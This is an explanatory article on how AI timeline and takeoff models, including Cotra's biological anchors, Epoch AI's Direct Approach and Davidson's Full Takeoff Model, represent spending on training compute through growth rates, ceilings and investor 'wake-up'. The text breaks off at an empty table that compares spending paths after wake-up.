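# How AI timeline and takeoff models represent spending on compute: growth rates, ceilings and revenue feedback

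## Why a forecast of AI progress needs a spending path

Compute-based forecasting uses the amount of computation that developers can afford to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. A forecaster first sets a compute requirement, which is the amount of computation it would take to train an AI that good, and then projects how much computation the best-funded developer could buy in each future year. The forecast date is the year in which the affordable amount reaches the requirement.

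A training run is the computation that produces one AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, because the numbers are so large. Google trained PaLM, a 2022 language model, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The hypotheses she trusts most give median requirements from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long a model must act before its trainers can tell whether a change has helped.

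Because the compute requirement is so uncertain, the forecast has to give a probability for each year instead of one date. The chance of transformative AI by 2050, for example, is the probability that the required compute is less than what developers could afford by then. Cotra's estimate was about 47%, compared with 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100, according to *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

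Cotra built the affordable side from three trends: better algorithms, cheaper computation, and willingness to spend, meaning how much someone will pay for AI computing power in a given year. A rough calculation shows that higher spending alone would not be enough. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson's best guess was that training an AI to do practically every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A leading Nvidia chip costs about $30,000 and performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, according to *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation. That is 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar, so finishing Davidson's training run within a year would take $10¹⁸ of these chips, about 10,000 times the world's yearly economic output. Better chips and algorithms have to close most of that gap, and exactly how much depends on the spending path.

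### The identity behind the forecasts

Davidson states the relation in one line:

*effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency*

Effective compute is computation adjusted for better algorithms. Software efficiency is the number of effective FLOP that one actual FLOP is worth, relative to a base year. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP spent on training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Cotra represents the same kind of progress as a compute requirement that shrinks over time. The two treatments are equivalent, so using both would count every algorithmic advance twice.

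Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add:

*g(effective compute) = g(dollars spent) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(software efficiency)*

Here *g* can be either a continuous growth rate or a number of OOMs per year. Doubling every year adds 0.30 OOMs a year, and doubling every three years adds 0.10.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training run costs $1 billion today and that this cost doubles every year. FLOP per dollar doubles every three years, and software efficiency doubles every two. After eight years the largest run costs $256 billion, and its funders limit further growth in spending to 3% a year, the growth rate of the economy.

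| OOMs gained per year | First eight years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| FLOP per dollar | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Software efficiency | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Effective compute | 0.55 | 0.26 |

Progress drops to less than half its earlier pace, even though improvements in chip design and algorithms have not slowed. If the compute requirement is 6 OOMs above today's largest run, developers meet it after 14 years, rather than the 11 it would have taken if spending had kept doubling. The slowdown does not delay developers in meeting a requirement 4 OOMs away, which takes a little over seven years.

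Davidson estimates a similar slowdown. Leaving aside any help from AI itself, he expects the effective compute of the largest training run to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by about 0.4 once developers can no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips used for it. The historical record falls in the faster phase. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because of increased spending.

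The invented example leaves out AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the research that improves AI, which could mask the bend. It would speed up the growth of software efficiency and FLOP per dollar, perhaps just as spending approaches its limit. In Davidson's best-guess simulation, going from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them takes about 5 years with this effect and about 12 years without it. If that is roughly right, spending matters much more before automation takes hold than after.

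### Four amounts of money called "AI spending"

The dollar term in the identity is the cost of the computation in a single final training run, excluding salaries and earlier failed attempts. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that this cost grew by 0.49 OOMs a year between 2009 and 2022, roughly tripling every year.

A forecast of a company's compute budget does not determine the size of its largest training run, because the budget also pays for experiments and for inference, the running of finished models for users. The company can enlarge its largest run without spending more by moving chips from other work. It can also train a smaller model and let it "think" for longer. In *GATE*, each 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of extra inference compute can replace about 1 order of magnitude of training compute, up to a limit.

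Yearly world investment in AI computing is larger still, since it covers every company's chips and data centres. Davidson relates it to the largest single run with a second identity, in which the dollars spent on that run equal world spending on FLOP times the fraction of the world's FLOP that goes into it. That fraction can rise quickly for a few years before it reaches a cap, while world chip production can grow only as new factories are built.

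Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports an estimate that capital spending by big AI firms will be $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. Not all of that is for AI chips. Anyone who mistook a trillion-dollar total for the cost of one training run would start the invented example a thousand times too high, an error equal to ten years of doublings.

Investment also differs from computing power in use, because chips bought last year are still running. GATE tracks a stock of computing power, which grows with new investment and shrinks with depreciation. It includes an adjustment cost, the extra cost of expanding the stock quickly. When buyers worldwide all want more chips at once, the supply chain strains and each additional chip costs more. Twice the money then buys less than twice the computation, so FLOP per dollar depends on the amount spent, though the simple identity might suggest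 that the two are independent.

Spending on chip or software research raises FLOP per dollar or software efficiency, usually after a delay, rather than buying training computation directly. Davidson gives hardware research and software research their own growth rates, separate from spending on training runs, and GATE also separates research investment from investment in computing power. In GATE, a better algorithm improves every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only with new purchases. Spending on experiments is harder to classify because experiments use computing power to improve software. Davidson treats this computing power as an input to software research that could become a bottleneck.

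### What a spending rule has to specify

A simple spending rule has three settings. The starting level is what the relevant buyer spends in the first year. The growth rate is how fast that amount rises. The spending ceiling is the largest share of economic output that AI spending can reach in the model. Output here means either gross domestic product (GDP), the yearly output of one country, or gross world product (GWP), the yearly output of the world.

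Some models include spending assumptions as explicit inputs. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Epoch AI's Direct Approach model has one input for "current spending", meaning spending on the largest reasonable training run in 2023, and another for "yearly growth in spending".

An error in the starting level usually matters least of the three. In the invented example, starting at half the level delays spending by one year in reaching the ceiling. An error in the growth rate gets worse every year until spending reaches the ceiling. The ceiling has no effect until then, but afterwards spending can grow only as fast as output, because the ceiling is a fixed share of output.

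Forecasters also have to decide where the spending path comes from. They can fix it in advance, which makes it exogenous, or have the model calculate it from its own results, such as the extra output AI has brought to the economy, which makes it endogenous. An exogenous path is easy to change and to compare with company accounts, but it keeps rising on schedule even if AI disappoints in the simulation. An endogenous path can respond to disappointment or success, but it needs a theory of who invests and why, and a mistake in that theory directly affects the forecast dates.

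Davidson chooses the growth rates by hand and admits that the model's assumptions about investment are "hacky", since it leaves out investors' incentives. But he measures spending on the largest training run as a share of world output, which the model calculates, so when automation enlarges the economy, the training budget grows too.

### The five models

- Cotra's biological anchors report, a draft from July 2020, forecasts when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, with a median of 2050.
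- The Direct Approach model, which Epoch AI released in May 2023, gives a probability for the arrival of transformative AI over time.
- Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from 2023, forecasts when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, and its spending growth changes at "wake-up", the point at which investors recognise AI's potential.
- GATE, which Epoch AI published in March 2025, simulates how AI takes over labour tasks and what that does to economic output, with an imaginary planner choosing how much to invest.
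- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a first model with its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025 and a successor, the AI Futures Model, around the end of that year; the successor forecasts the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.

An Automated Coder could exist well before AI can do every cognitive task, so an earlier date for it doesn't necessarily reflect more optimism about spending. Some forecasts also go out of date faster than others. In the three months after the AI Futures Model came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). GATE's dates deserve the least weight, because Epoch AI intends the model to show broad patterns and calls its quantitative predictions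 "substantially more uncertain and unreliable".

Davidson ran his model on the same distribution of compute requirements as Cotra, so their forecasts give the cleanest comparison. His median date for full automation of cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than the date Cotra's biological anchors framework gives for its own, easier milestone. Open Philanthropy's report attributes the difference to a higher maximum spend on the largest training run, the speed-up from AI automation, and the option of running AI systems for longer to make up for less training.

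## Fixed growth up to a share of output: biological anchors and the Direct Approach

The spending rule in Cotra's biological anchors report has four spreadsheet inputs. The cost of the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025, measured in 2020 dollars, and initially doubles every two years. It cannot exceed 1% of the GDP of the world's largest national economy, which grows by 3% a year. The sheet covers 2025 to 2100, and its spending path is exogenous.

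Leaving aside a slowdown near the ceiling, the rule is:

*cost of the largest run in year t = the smaller of $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025)/2) and 1% of GDP in year t*

US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, and 3% growth turns that into about $24 trillion by 2025. The ceiling therefore starts at $240 billion, which is 240 times the cost of the largest run. Spending gains on the ceiling at the difference between two growth rates. A two-year doubling is a continuous growth rate of 0.347 a year, and 3% GDP growth is 0.030, so:

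*years until spending meets the ceiling = ln(240) ÷ (0.347 − 0.030) ≈ 17*

The two lines meet in 2042, at about $400 billion. Spending rises by 2.6 OOMs by then, and by only another 0.7 in the remaining 58 years. In the same sheet, FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, which adds 2.1 OOMs by 2042. Rising budgets therefore account for more than half of the growth in raw computation before spending reaches the ceiling, and about a tenth just afterwards.

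### How Cotra arrived at the numbers

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects Cotra's arguments for each setting. The $1 billion is partly an extrapolation. Cotra guessed that the most expensive unreleased model of 2020 had cost $2 million to $8 million, compared with $1 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system. Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes ten doublings, or one every six months for five years. She thought this pace matched recent growth and that a company like Google could afford it.

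The growth she had in mind came from a 2018 OpenAI analysis, in which the computation in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. Later work with more data suggests a doubling time of about six months. Cotra also argued that excitement about deep learning would let several companies pay for runs costing a few hundred million dollars, even with little revenue from them. That argument supports a figure of a few hundred million dollars rather than a billion, and her conservative forecast for 2025 was $300 million. According to Epoch AI's guide to her report, she began the projection in 2025 because she expected the rapid scale-up to end around then.

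Cotra derived the two-year doubling by estimating what one company could pay in 2040 and joining that point to the one for 2025, rather than by extending a trend. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Such companies were worth about ten times their cash, close to $1 trillion, and Cotra thought one of them might borrow 10% to 50% of its value for a large AI project. That would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected these companies to grow faster than the economy if AI kept improving, so a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars seemed possible by 2040.

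Cotra estimated that a whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run, and settled on $100 billion for that run.

Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to "about two years", but doubling every two years without slowing would give $181 billion in 2040, nearly twice the $100 billion used to derive the rate.

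A more serious weakness is that the $100 billion is Cotra's estimate of what a company would pay if it believed a transformative model was within its reach. The sheet applies the same spending path whether the compute requirement is 10³¹ FLOP or 10³⁸, although a company still seven OOMs short would have much less reason to borrow half its market value.

Cotra based the ceiling of 1% of GDP on the costs of the Manhattan and Apollo projects, and took the 3% from average US growth over the last few decades. She considered using a share of GWP instead, because a multinational company's fortunes may follow the world economy more closely than any one country's, which can make a national ceiling seem too low. But with GWP she wanted to lower the percentage, because she thought people would coordinate less well across the whole world than within a group the size of a nation. She kept GDP because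 it offered more reference points.

If the ceiling were 1% of GWP instead of 1% of $24 trillion, spending would reach it about five years later, around 2047. GWP is nearly five times $24 trillion, so spending could double a little over two more times first.

Cotra also described a more principled method, which she did not carry out. A modeller could estimate the economic surplus that a transformative model would create and the share its developer would keep, then work out how much a rational firm of a given size should invest. She guessed that real companies would spend less because they could not raise enough capital.

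### The slowdown near the ceiling

In Cotra's sheet, spending doubles every two years only at the start of the period. As spending nears 1% of GDP, each doubling takes longer, until spending grows only as fast as the economy. If the economy grows 3% a year, that is one doubling every 23 years. The 17-year calculation therefore gives the earliest date, 2042, that spending could reach the ceiling from these starting values.

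Published accounts of the sheet disagree about the initial doubling time for spending. Epoch AI gives two years. Hadshar lists 2.5 years and treats it as applying from 2025 onwards, which Cotra agreed made sense when she reviewed the comparison. But Hadshar's account of Cotra's reasoning has a doubling time of two years until 2040 and a longer one after that, so the 2.5 years may partly reflect the slowdown. If spending doubled every 2.5 years throughout, it would reach the ceiling after 22 years, in 2047.

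### What superforecasters' inputs do to the forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. About 30 of them answered a question on the computing cost of the largest AI experiment. Their median for the end of 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar infers a doubling time of 8.4 years from that figure and their median for 2050.

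On those numbers, the largest run costs about $300 million in 2050, when Cotra's ceiling is roughly $500 billion. Spending would take more than 160 years to reach the ceiling. Even with the most aggressive superforecaster inputs, a starting level of $70 million and a doubling time of 6.7 years, spending reaches $1 billion in about 2050, 25 years later than in Cotra's forecast.

Hadshar entered the superforecasters' numbers for spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress into Cotra's spreadsheet and left its other inputs unchanged, including the compute requirements. The table gives the resulting probability that a developer can afford the computation for transformative AI.

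| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's own (2020) | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Hadshar finds that the doubling time of spending is the biggest single cause of the 40-year delay in the median. A rough calculation for 2050 supports this, with gaps of about 3.2 OOMs in spending and about 0.9 in FLOP per dollar. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, though they were answering a narrower question about image classification.

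Much of the disagreement comes from method. Many XPT forecasters applied a modest multiplier to the cost of a recent training run, while Cotra worked backwards from what a rich company could afford. Some forecasters noted that the largest runs had cost around $10 million for several years, and others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth in model size. Forecasters also cited cost-cutting at Meta and Google and a shortage of training text. One team thought developers might assemble AI from separately trained modules, which would keep each experiment small even as total spending rose. A few forecasters instead suggested that explosive economic growth driven by AI could allow almost unlimited spending.

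Spending has grown faster than the low forecasts predicted. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million, which was already above the superforecasters' median for 2024. This weakens the case for a date of 2090 for anyone who accepts the rest of Cotra's model.

The superforecasters themselves did not accept it. They gave transformative AI, which the tournament defined as a year in which world output rises by more than 15%, a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070. With their inputs, Cotra's spreadsheet gives about 35% by that year. If they had believed her compute requirements, they might well have forecast higher spending too, since there is more reason to spend on transformative AI when it seems achievable.

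### Cotra's revisions and the cost of real training runs

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, even though she had become slightly more pessimistic about spending. Technology shares had fallen sharply, and she now thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was a little less likely.

Her estimate of FLOP per dollar changed much more. She had based the original on the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and its replacement, the A100, did 2 to 3 times as much computation per dollar. Big companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to use more of their chips' capacity. Together these corrections raised her figure for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Spending that doubled every two years would take six and a half years to grow by the same factor.

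It is hard to establish whether anyone spent $1 billion on a single training run in 2025, because companies rarely publish their costs. *Compute (AI Capabilities)*, an online research summary, lists $4–12 million for GPT-3 in 2020, $78 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2024. It also reports a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on one run in 2025.

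The price of chip time gives another check on Cotra's $1 billion starting figure. Using 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips exclusively for three months costs about $500 million, although building the data centre costs about ten times as much. That chip time is enough for a training run of roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the 4 × 10²⁶ in Cotra's original sheet for 2025. Her $1 billion was probably somewhat high, but by a factor of a few at most. Starting at $500 million instead would delay the whole spending path by about two years.

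Cotra's spending forecasts for earlier years were also high. She thought it quite likely that a developer would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost less than $20 million, so the first forecast was not met unless a company had an unreleased model that cost several times as much.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says Cotra's estimates of willingness to spend and the price of computation were close. It says her dates were too late mostly because she expected algorithmic progress to improve efficiency by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. The comparison draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who combined Epoch AI's data on recent years with projections of companies' plans.

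Cotra expected the cost of the largest training run to quadruple every year until 2025 and then to rise 1.4-fold a year. Combined with her chip prices, the slower rate makes raw training computation grow about 1.9-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold according to the Epoch AI figures in the retrospective. Longer training runs, which Cotra left out, explain some of the gap, but they would have to lengthen very quickly to explain all of it. If the faster growth continues, her doubling time for spending after 2025 will look too long, even though her starting point for 2025 was too high.

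According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2022 that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single numbers for inputs such as the halving time of compute prices, rather than distributions that change over time. Hobbhahn also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did.

The objection applies equally to spending. The cost of the largest run would reach Cotra's ceiling in 2033 if it doubled every year, and in 2052 if it doubled every three years. The headline probabilities don't reflect that range. Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast, which give a 2% and 45% chance of transformative AI by 2036, compared with 18% in her best guess. But these are separate scenarios, and readers have to decide how likely each one is.

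### The Direct Approach: the same rule with uncertain settings

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, from 2023, keeps Cotra's structure but replaces most of the single numbers with distributions. Each run of the model draws growth rates for spending and GWP, a spending ceiling, and values for chips, algorithms and the compute requirement. The forecast for a given year is the share of runs in which developers can afford the required compute by then.

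Spending starts at $61 million in 2023, Epoch AI's tentative guess at the cost of GPT-4, updated for a year of growth. The ceiling is a share of gross world product (GWP), with an 80% interval from 0.0137% to 1.46%. The model uses a 2023 GWP of $117 trillion, so the interval for that year runs from $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. Epoch AI calls these values tentative.

The distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the share (measured in percent) follows a bell curve, with a mean of −1.96 and a standard deviation of 1.82. The median share is therefore e^(−1.96), or 0.14%, which was about $165 billion in 2023. The published equations don't prevent the ceiling from exceeding total world output, although that would happen in only about one simulation in 6,500.

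Some cap is necessary because spending can't keep growing at recent rates for long. If spending on the largest run nearly tripled every year from $61 million, it would exceed US GDP around 2035. Lennart Heim, who led work on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has warned that the hardware for one frontier model could in theory cost that much by about the mid-2030s (Fortune, 2024). He added that a model's abilities would need to be "quite good" before anyone spent even 1% of GDP on a single run.

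Epoch AI's model brings spending up to the ceiling along a smooth curve:

*κ(v, l) = l × (1 − exp(−v/l))*

Here *v* is what the largest run would cost if growth continued without limit, *l* is that year's ceiling in dollars, and κ is what the developer actually spends. When *v* is a tenth of *l*, the ceiling reduces spending to 5% below *v*. When *v* equals *l*, actual spending is 63% of the ceiling, and when *v* is three times *l*, it is 95%. From then on, spending grows at almost the same rate as GWP.

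The curve lowers spending by at most a factor of 1.6, or 0.2 OOMs, compared with letting spending rise freely until it hits the ceiling. The gap is largest when *v* equals *l*, and on Cotra's path it would be a little over a year of growth. Whether spending approaches the ceiling smoothly or abruptly therefore matters much less than the growth rate or the height of the ceiling.

### Two growth rates in one model description

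Epoch AI's description of the model gives two incompatible growth rates for spending. The main text has an 80% interval of 146% to 246% a year, with a midpoint of 196%. The equations in the appendix draw the rate from a normal distribution with a mean of 62.7% and a standard deviation of 22.3 percentage points, which gives an 80% interval of 34% to 91%.

The change log explains the conflict. On 20 October 2023 Epoch AI replaced its interval for investment growth, which had been 34% to 91%, but the old numbers stayed in the appendix. The same seems to have happened with algorithmic progress, where the appendix still has an interval that Epoch AI abandoned in July.

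Epoch AI raised the rate because it now bases its interval on the cost trend across all the significant training runs in its dataset. It considers this sounder than its earlier approach, which followed only the very largest runs. Both trends come from the cost study behind its estimate that training costs roughly tripled every year. The argument for the change is that there are few very large runs, so their trend is less certain. The argument against it is that the model uses the cost of the largest run, and the cost of smaller projects can grow faster for a while as they catch up.

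The limited evidence since then favours the higher rate. From Epoch AI's starting figure of $61 million in 2023, growth of 62.7% gives $99 million for 2024, and growth of 196% gives $181 million. *Compute (AI Capabilities)* lists Gemini Ultra at $191 million. But it also lists GPT-4 at $78 million, which is above Epoch AI's starting figure, so some of the apparent growth may only reflect different ways of estimating cost.

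The two rates lead to very different paths. The next table combines each rate with the median ceiling of 0.14% of GWP and GWP growth of 2.58% a year, the mean in the appendix. It omits a one-year lag in the published equations. The biological anchors column uses the two-year doubling and an abrupt stop at 1% of US GDP. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Biological anchors | Direct Approach, 62.7% growth | Direct Approach, 196% growth |
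|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 2030 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 91 |
| 2035 | 32 | 20 | 224 |
| 2040 | 181 | 155 | 254 |
| 2045 | 433 | 289 | 289 |

At its old growth rate, the Direct Approach starts much lower than Cotra's path but comes close to it by the late 2030s. The new rate puts spending about ten years ahead of the old one, with uncapped spending reaching the ceiling in 2030 instead of 2040. The projections differ most in 2030, when the highest is about 50 times the lowest. By 2040, the highest is only 1.6 times the lowest.

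Faster growth also reduces how much the height of the ceiling affects when spending reaches it. If uncapped spending grows 196% a year, it passes the bottom of Epoch AI's 80% interval in 2028 and the top in late 2032, even though the top is more than 100 times as high. If it grows 62.7% a year, it passes them in 2035 and 2045.

Epoch AI reports a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. On the faster path in the table, spending reaches $37 billion in 2029, only about a tenth less than it would be without the ceiling, so the ceiling has very little effect on the median. It matters more in the distribution's long late tail, where a tenth of the simulations have not produced transformative AI by 2084.

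Differences other than spending also contribute to the 21-year gap between this median and Cotra's. Epoch AI derives its compute requirement from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data, and it assumes faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. Epoch AI does not present the result as its considered view of when transformative AI will arrive.

A modeller can also set the ceiling in dollars. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a short reworking of Cotra's report, caps the cost of the largest run at $1 billion in one scenario and $100 billion in another. The essay argues that companies are unlikely to spend more than $100 billion unless human-level AI already exists or is about to. Cotra's spending path starts at $1 billion, the lower of the two ceilings. Unlike a share of output, a fixed ceiling doesn't rise as the economy grows,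 so once spending reaches it, all further progress in the essay's forecast has to come from cheaper computation.

In the Direct Approach, the economy affects spending only through that slow growth, and spending does not affect the economy in return. Each simulation draws a fixed growth rate for GWP, with an 80% interval from 0.4% to 4.75% a year. AI that added a great deal to world output without yet being transformative would raise neither the ceiling nor the amount investors are willing to pay. Epoch AI acknowledges that extrapolating trends this way can overstate the chance of especially long timelines, compared with models that calculate investment from the economic forces behind it.

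## Spending that changes pace when investors notice AI: the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model ties the pace of spending to what AI can do, whereas in Cotra's sheet and the Direct Approach spending depends on the date. Investment grows at one set of rates until AI could readily automate 6% of the world's cognitive tasks, a point Davidson calls "wake-up". It then grows at a second set of rates until it reaches ceilings, which Davidson expresses as shares of world resources.

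The model runs in small time steps. In each step, the effective compute of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, capital, labour and effective compute together produce goods and services, hardware research and software research, and that output determines how much capital, computing power and automation the next step starts with. The website that accompanies Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets visitors change the settings and see how the model's predicted dates change.

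### What counts as wake-up

Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if companies would profit from reorganising the work around AI and could do so within a year. Companies need not have reorganised yet, so wake-up can come before AI earns much money.

The threshold still represents a very large sum. Davidson estimates that about half of a $100 trillion world economy goes to labour, so 1% of cognitive tasks is worth about $500 billion a year and 6% about $3 trillion. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his 2023 study, he puts the market for AI chips at only about $20 billion. He expects governments, armed forces and technology companies to invest as fast as they can once they notice the difference. They would notice at the latest when AI was producing tens of trillions of dollars a year, but he thinks impressive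 demonstrations would probably persuade them much earlier.

The extra money could come from AI companies' own revenue or from outside investors. Davidson models neither in detail, so wake-up represents both, and the 6% is his best guess, as he explains in the summary from Open Philanthropy.

Wake-up depends on what AI can do, so its date depends on how much compute that ability requires. Davidson's best guess is 10³² FLOP for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and 10³⁶ for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do them all. He calls this four-OOM difference the "effective FLOP gap". A formula in the model's code gives 1.4 × 10³¹ FLOP for 10% of tasks and 3.7 × 10³⁰ for 5%. Wake-up therefore comes at about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 1.3 OOMs below the requirement for 20%.

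### Growth rates and ceilings

Davidson describes the numbers in his chapter "Rising AI investments" as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The table below gives his central values. The rates compound continuously, so 22% means growth by a factor of 1.25 a year and 110% means a factor of 3.

| Quantity | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
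| World purchases of AI chips | about 20% | 22% | 10% of GWP a year |
| Share of the world's computing power in the largest run | about 55% until 2030, then none | 75% | 10% |
| Cost of the largest run | about 75% until 2030, then the same as chip purchases | 97%, then 22% | 1% of GWP |
| Hardware research | 4% | 17% | 3% of GWP |
| Software research | 20% | 25% | none in the chapter |

The growth rate of the largest run's cost is the sum of the growth rates in the two rows above it, and its ceiling is the product of their ceilings. The early rates in all three rows follow from a projection in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Davidson expects the largest run to cost about $4 billion in 2030, 400 times as much as PaLM in 2022, while world purchases of AI chips rise only fivefold. He then assumes that the largest run's share of computing power stays constant until wake-up.

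Wake-up hardly changes the growth of chip purchases or software research, but it quadruples the growth rate of hardware research. For training runs, growth rises modestly, from about 75% to 97%, if wake-up comes before 2030, and from roughly 20% to 97% if it comes later.

Davidson's documents are inconsistent on several of these values. The chapter sets the chip ceiling at 10% of GWP, but then includes the question "Why 30%?", and a footnote uses 30% to derive a ceiling of 3% of GWP for a single training run. Open Philanthropy's summary gives 1% for a training run, which fits the 10% chip ceiling. It also caps hardware research at 1% of GWP instead of 3%.

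The growth rate of the largest run's share is 75% in the chapter's summary but 110% in the body, where Davidson guesses that the share grows by one OOM every two years. Open Philanthropy's version describes the growth as about threefold a year but gives the rate as 72%, which, as a continuous rate, only doubles the share each year. Davidson's estimate that effective compute initially grows by 0.7 OOMs a year fits the lower rate, since 110% would put it closer to 0.9.

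### Where the numbers come from

Davidson thinks that after wake-up, buyers would pay for as many chips as the industry could make, so he estimated how fast an industry can expand at most. Revenue at TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, grew by 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and by 29% a year at the end of that period. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew by 20% to 45% a year. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, and if the number of factories doubled in that time, growth would be 14% to 35% a year. He narrowed each range by judgement, averaged the three midpoints and got 22%. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he writes that he would be surprised if the true figure were below 10% or above 40%.

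None of the three comparisons is close. Wartime governments converted existing factories to make munitions, but existing factories can't be converted to make advanced chips. TSMC's workforce grew by only 8% a year, so the company might not have been able to keep up 29% growth for long. The 22% also refers only to the number of chips. Davidson leaves out the rise in chip prices that a rush of buyers would cause, so actual spending could grow much faster than 22% without the extra money buying more computation.

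Davidson bases the ceiling of 10% of GWP on the share of output that the world pays in wages, which is about 60%. If AI did the work of human brains, companies might spend a similar share on renting the chips it runs on. Davidson lowers this to 10% because running AI has other costs, and because scarce physical inputs might make AI labour worth less than human labour is now.

For the training share, Davidson used an estimate by Drew Lohn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that all the world's discrete graphics processors would perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP if they ran for a year. Davidson thinks a single training run could realistically use at most a tenth of the world's yearly computation, for example 30% of all computing power for four months. That would be 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 1,000 times the largest run of mid-2022.

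He expects rising budgets to use up most of this room by 2030, leaving 1 to 2 OOMs. The share grew by about 150% a year from 2012 to 2018, but he assumes it will grow more slowly because spreading one run over ever more chips is hard to engineer. He also thinks developers could conceivably gain 2 OOMs in one year, or take four years to gain one.

Davidson settled on 17% annual growth for hardware research, based on fields that grew quickly under pressure. US defence research grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research by 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. More recently, research spending grew by 17% a year at ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, and by 19% at Nvidia.

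He derived the ceiling on hardware research spending from the ratio of chip revenue to chip research spending, which he gives as six, although his own figures of $550 billion and $70 billion put it at nearly eight. He divided future chip sales of $30 trillion by six, then halved the result to $2.5 trillion because the world spends only about $2 trillion on all research today. With chip sales of $10 trillion and a ratio of eight, the ceiling would be about $1.3 trillion, much closer to Open Philanthropy's 1% of GWP.

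The evidence on software is thinner. Davidson measures research input by counting paper authors and adjusting for salaries. By this measure, it grew by 20% a year in computer vision from 2012 to 2020 and by 36% in language processing. He distrusts the higher numbers and assumes 25% a year after wake-up. The share of the world's computing power that runs AI systems doing software research also climbs quickly after wake-up, to a cap of about 10% in the full report and 20% in the summary.

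In the model, extra spending on hardware research is slow to improve hardware. Each doubling of *cumulative* research spending doubles FLOP per dollar about five times. But if yearly spending starts growing by 17% instead of 5%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach 10% growth, because decades of earlier spending make up most of it. Davidson worries that this makes the model too cautious, since funders might double their research budgets at once and then continue from there, but he is unsure whether chip researchers could use that much new money productively.

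### From wake-up to full automation

In Davidson's best-guess run, AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks around 2039 and all of them in 2044. Wake-up comes 1.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) before the 20% mark. At about 0.7 OOMs a year, that is roughly two years earlier, around 2037.

The next table uses a simplified calculation to compare the cost of the largest run after wake-up with two slower paths from the same start, in billions of dollars. It assumes that at wake-up the largest run costs $4 billion and uses 1% of the world's computing power, and it leaves out any extra economic growth from AI.

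| Years after wake-up | Davidson's rates | Doubling every two years, as in Cotra's sheet | No wake-up (20% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
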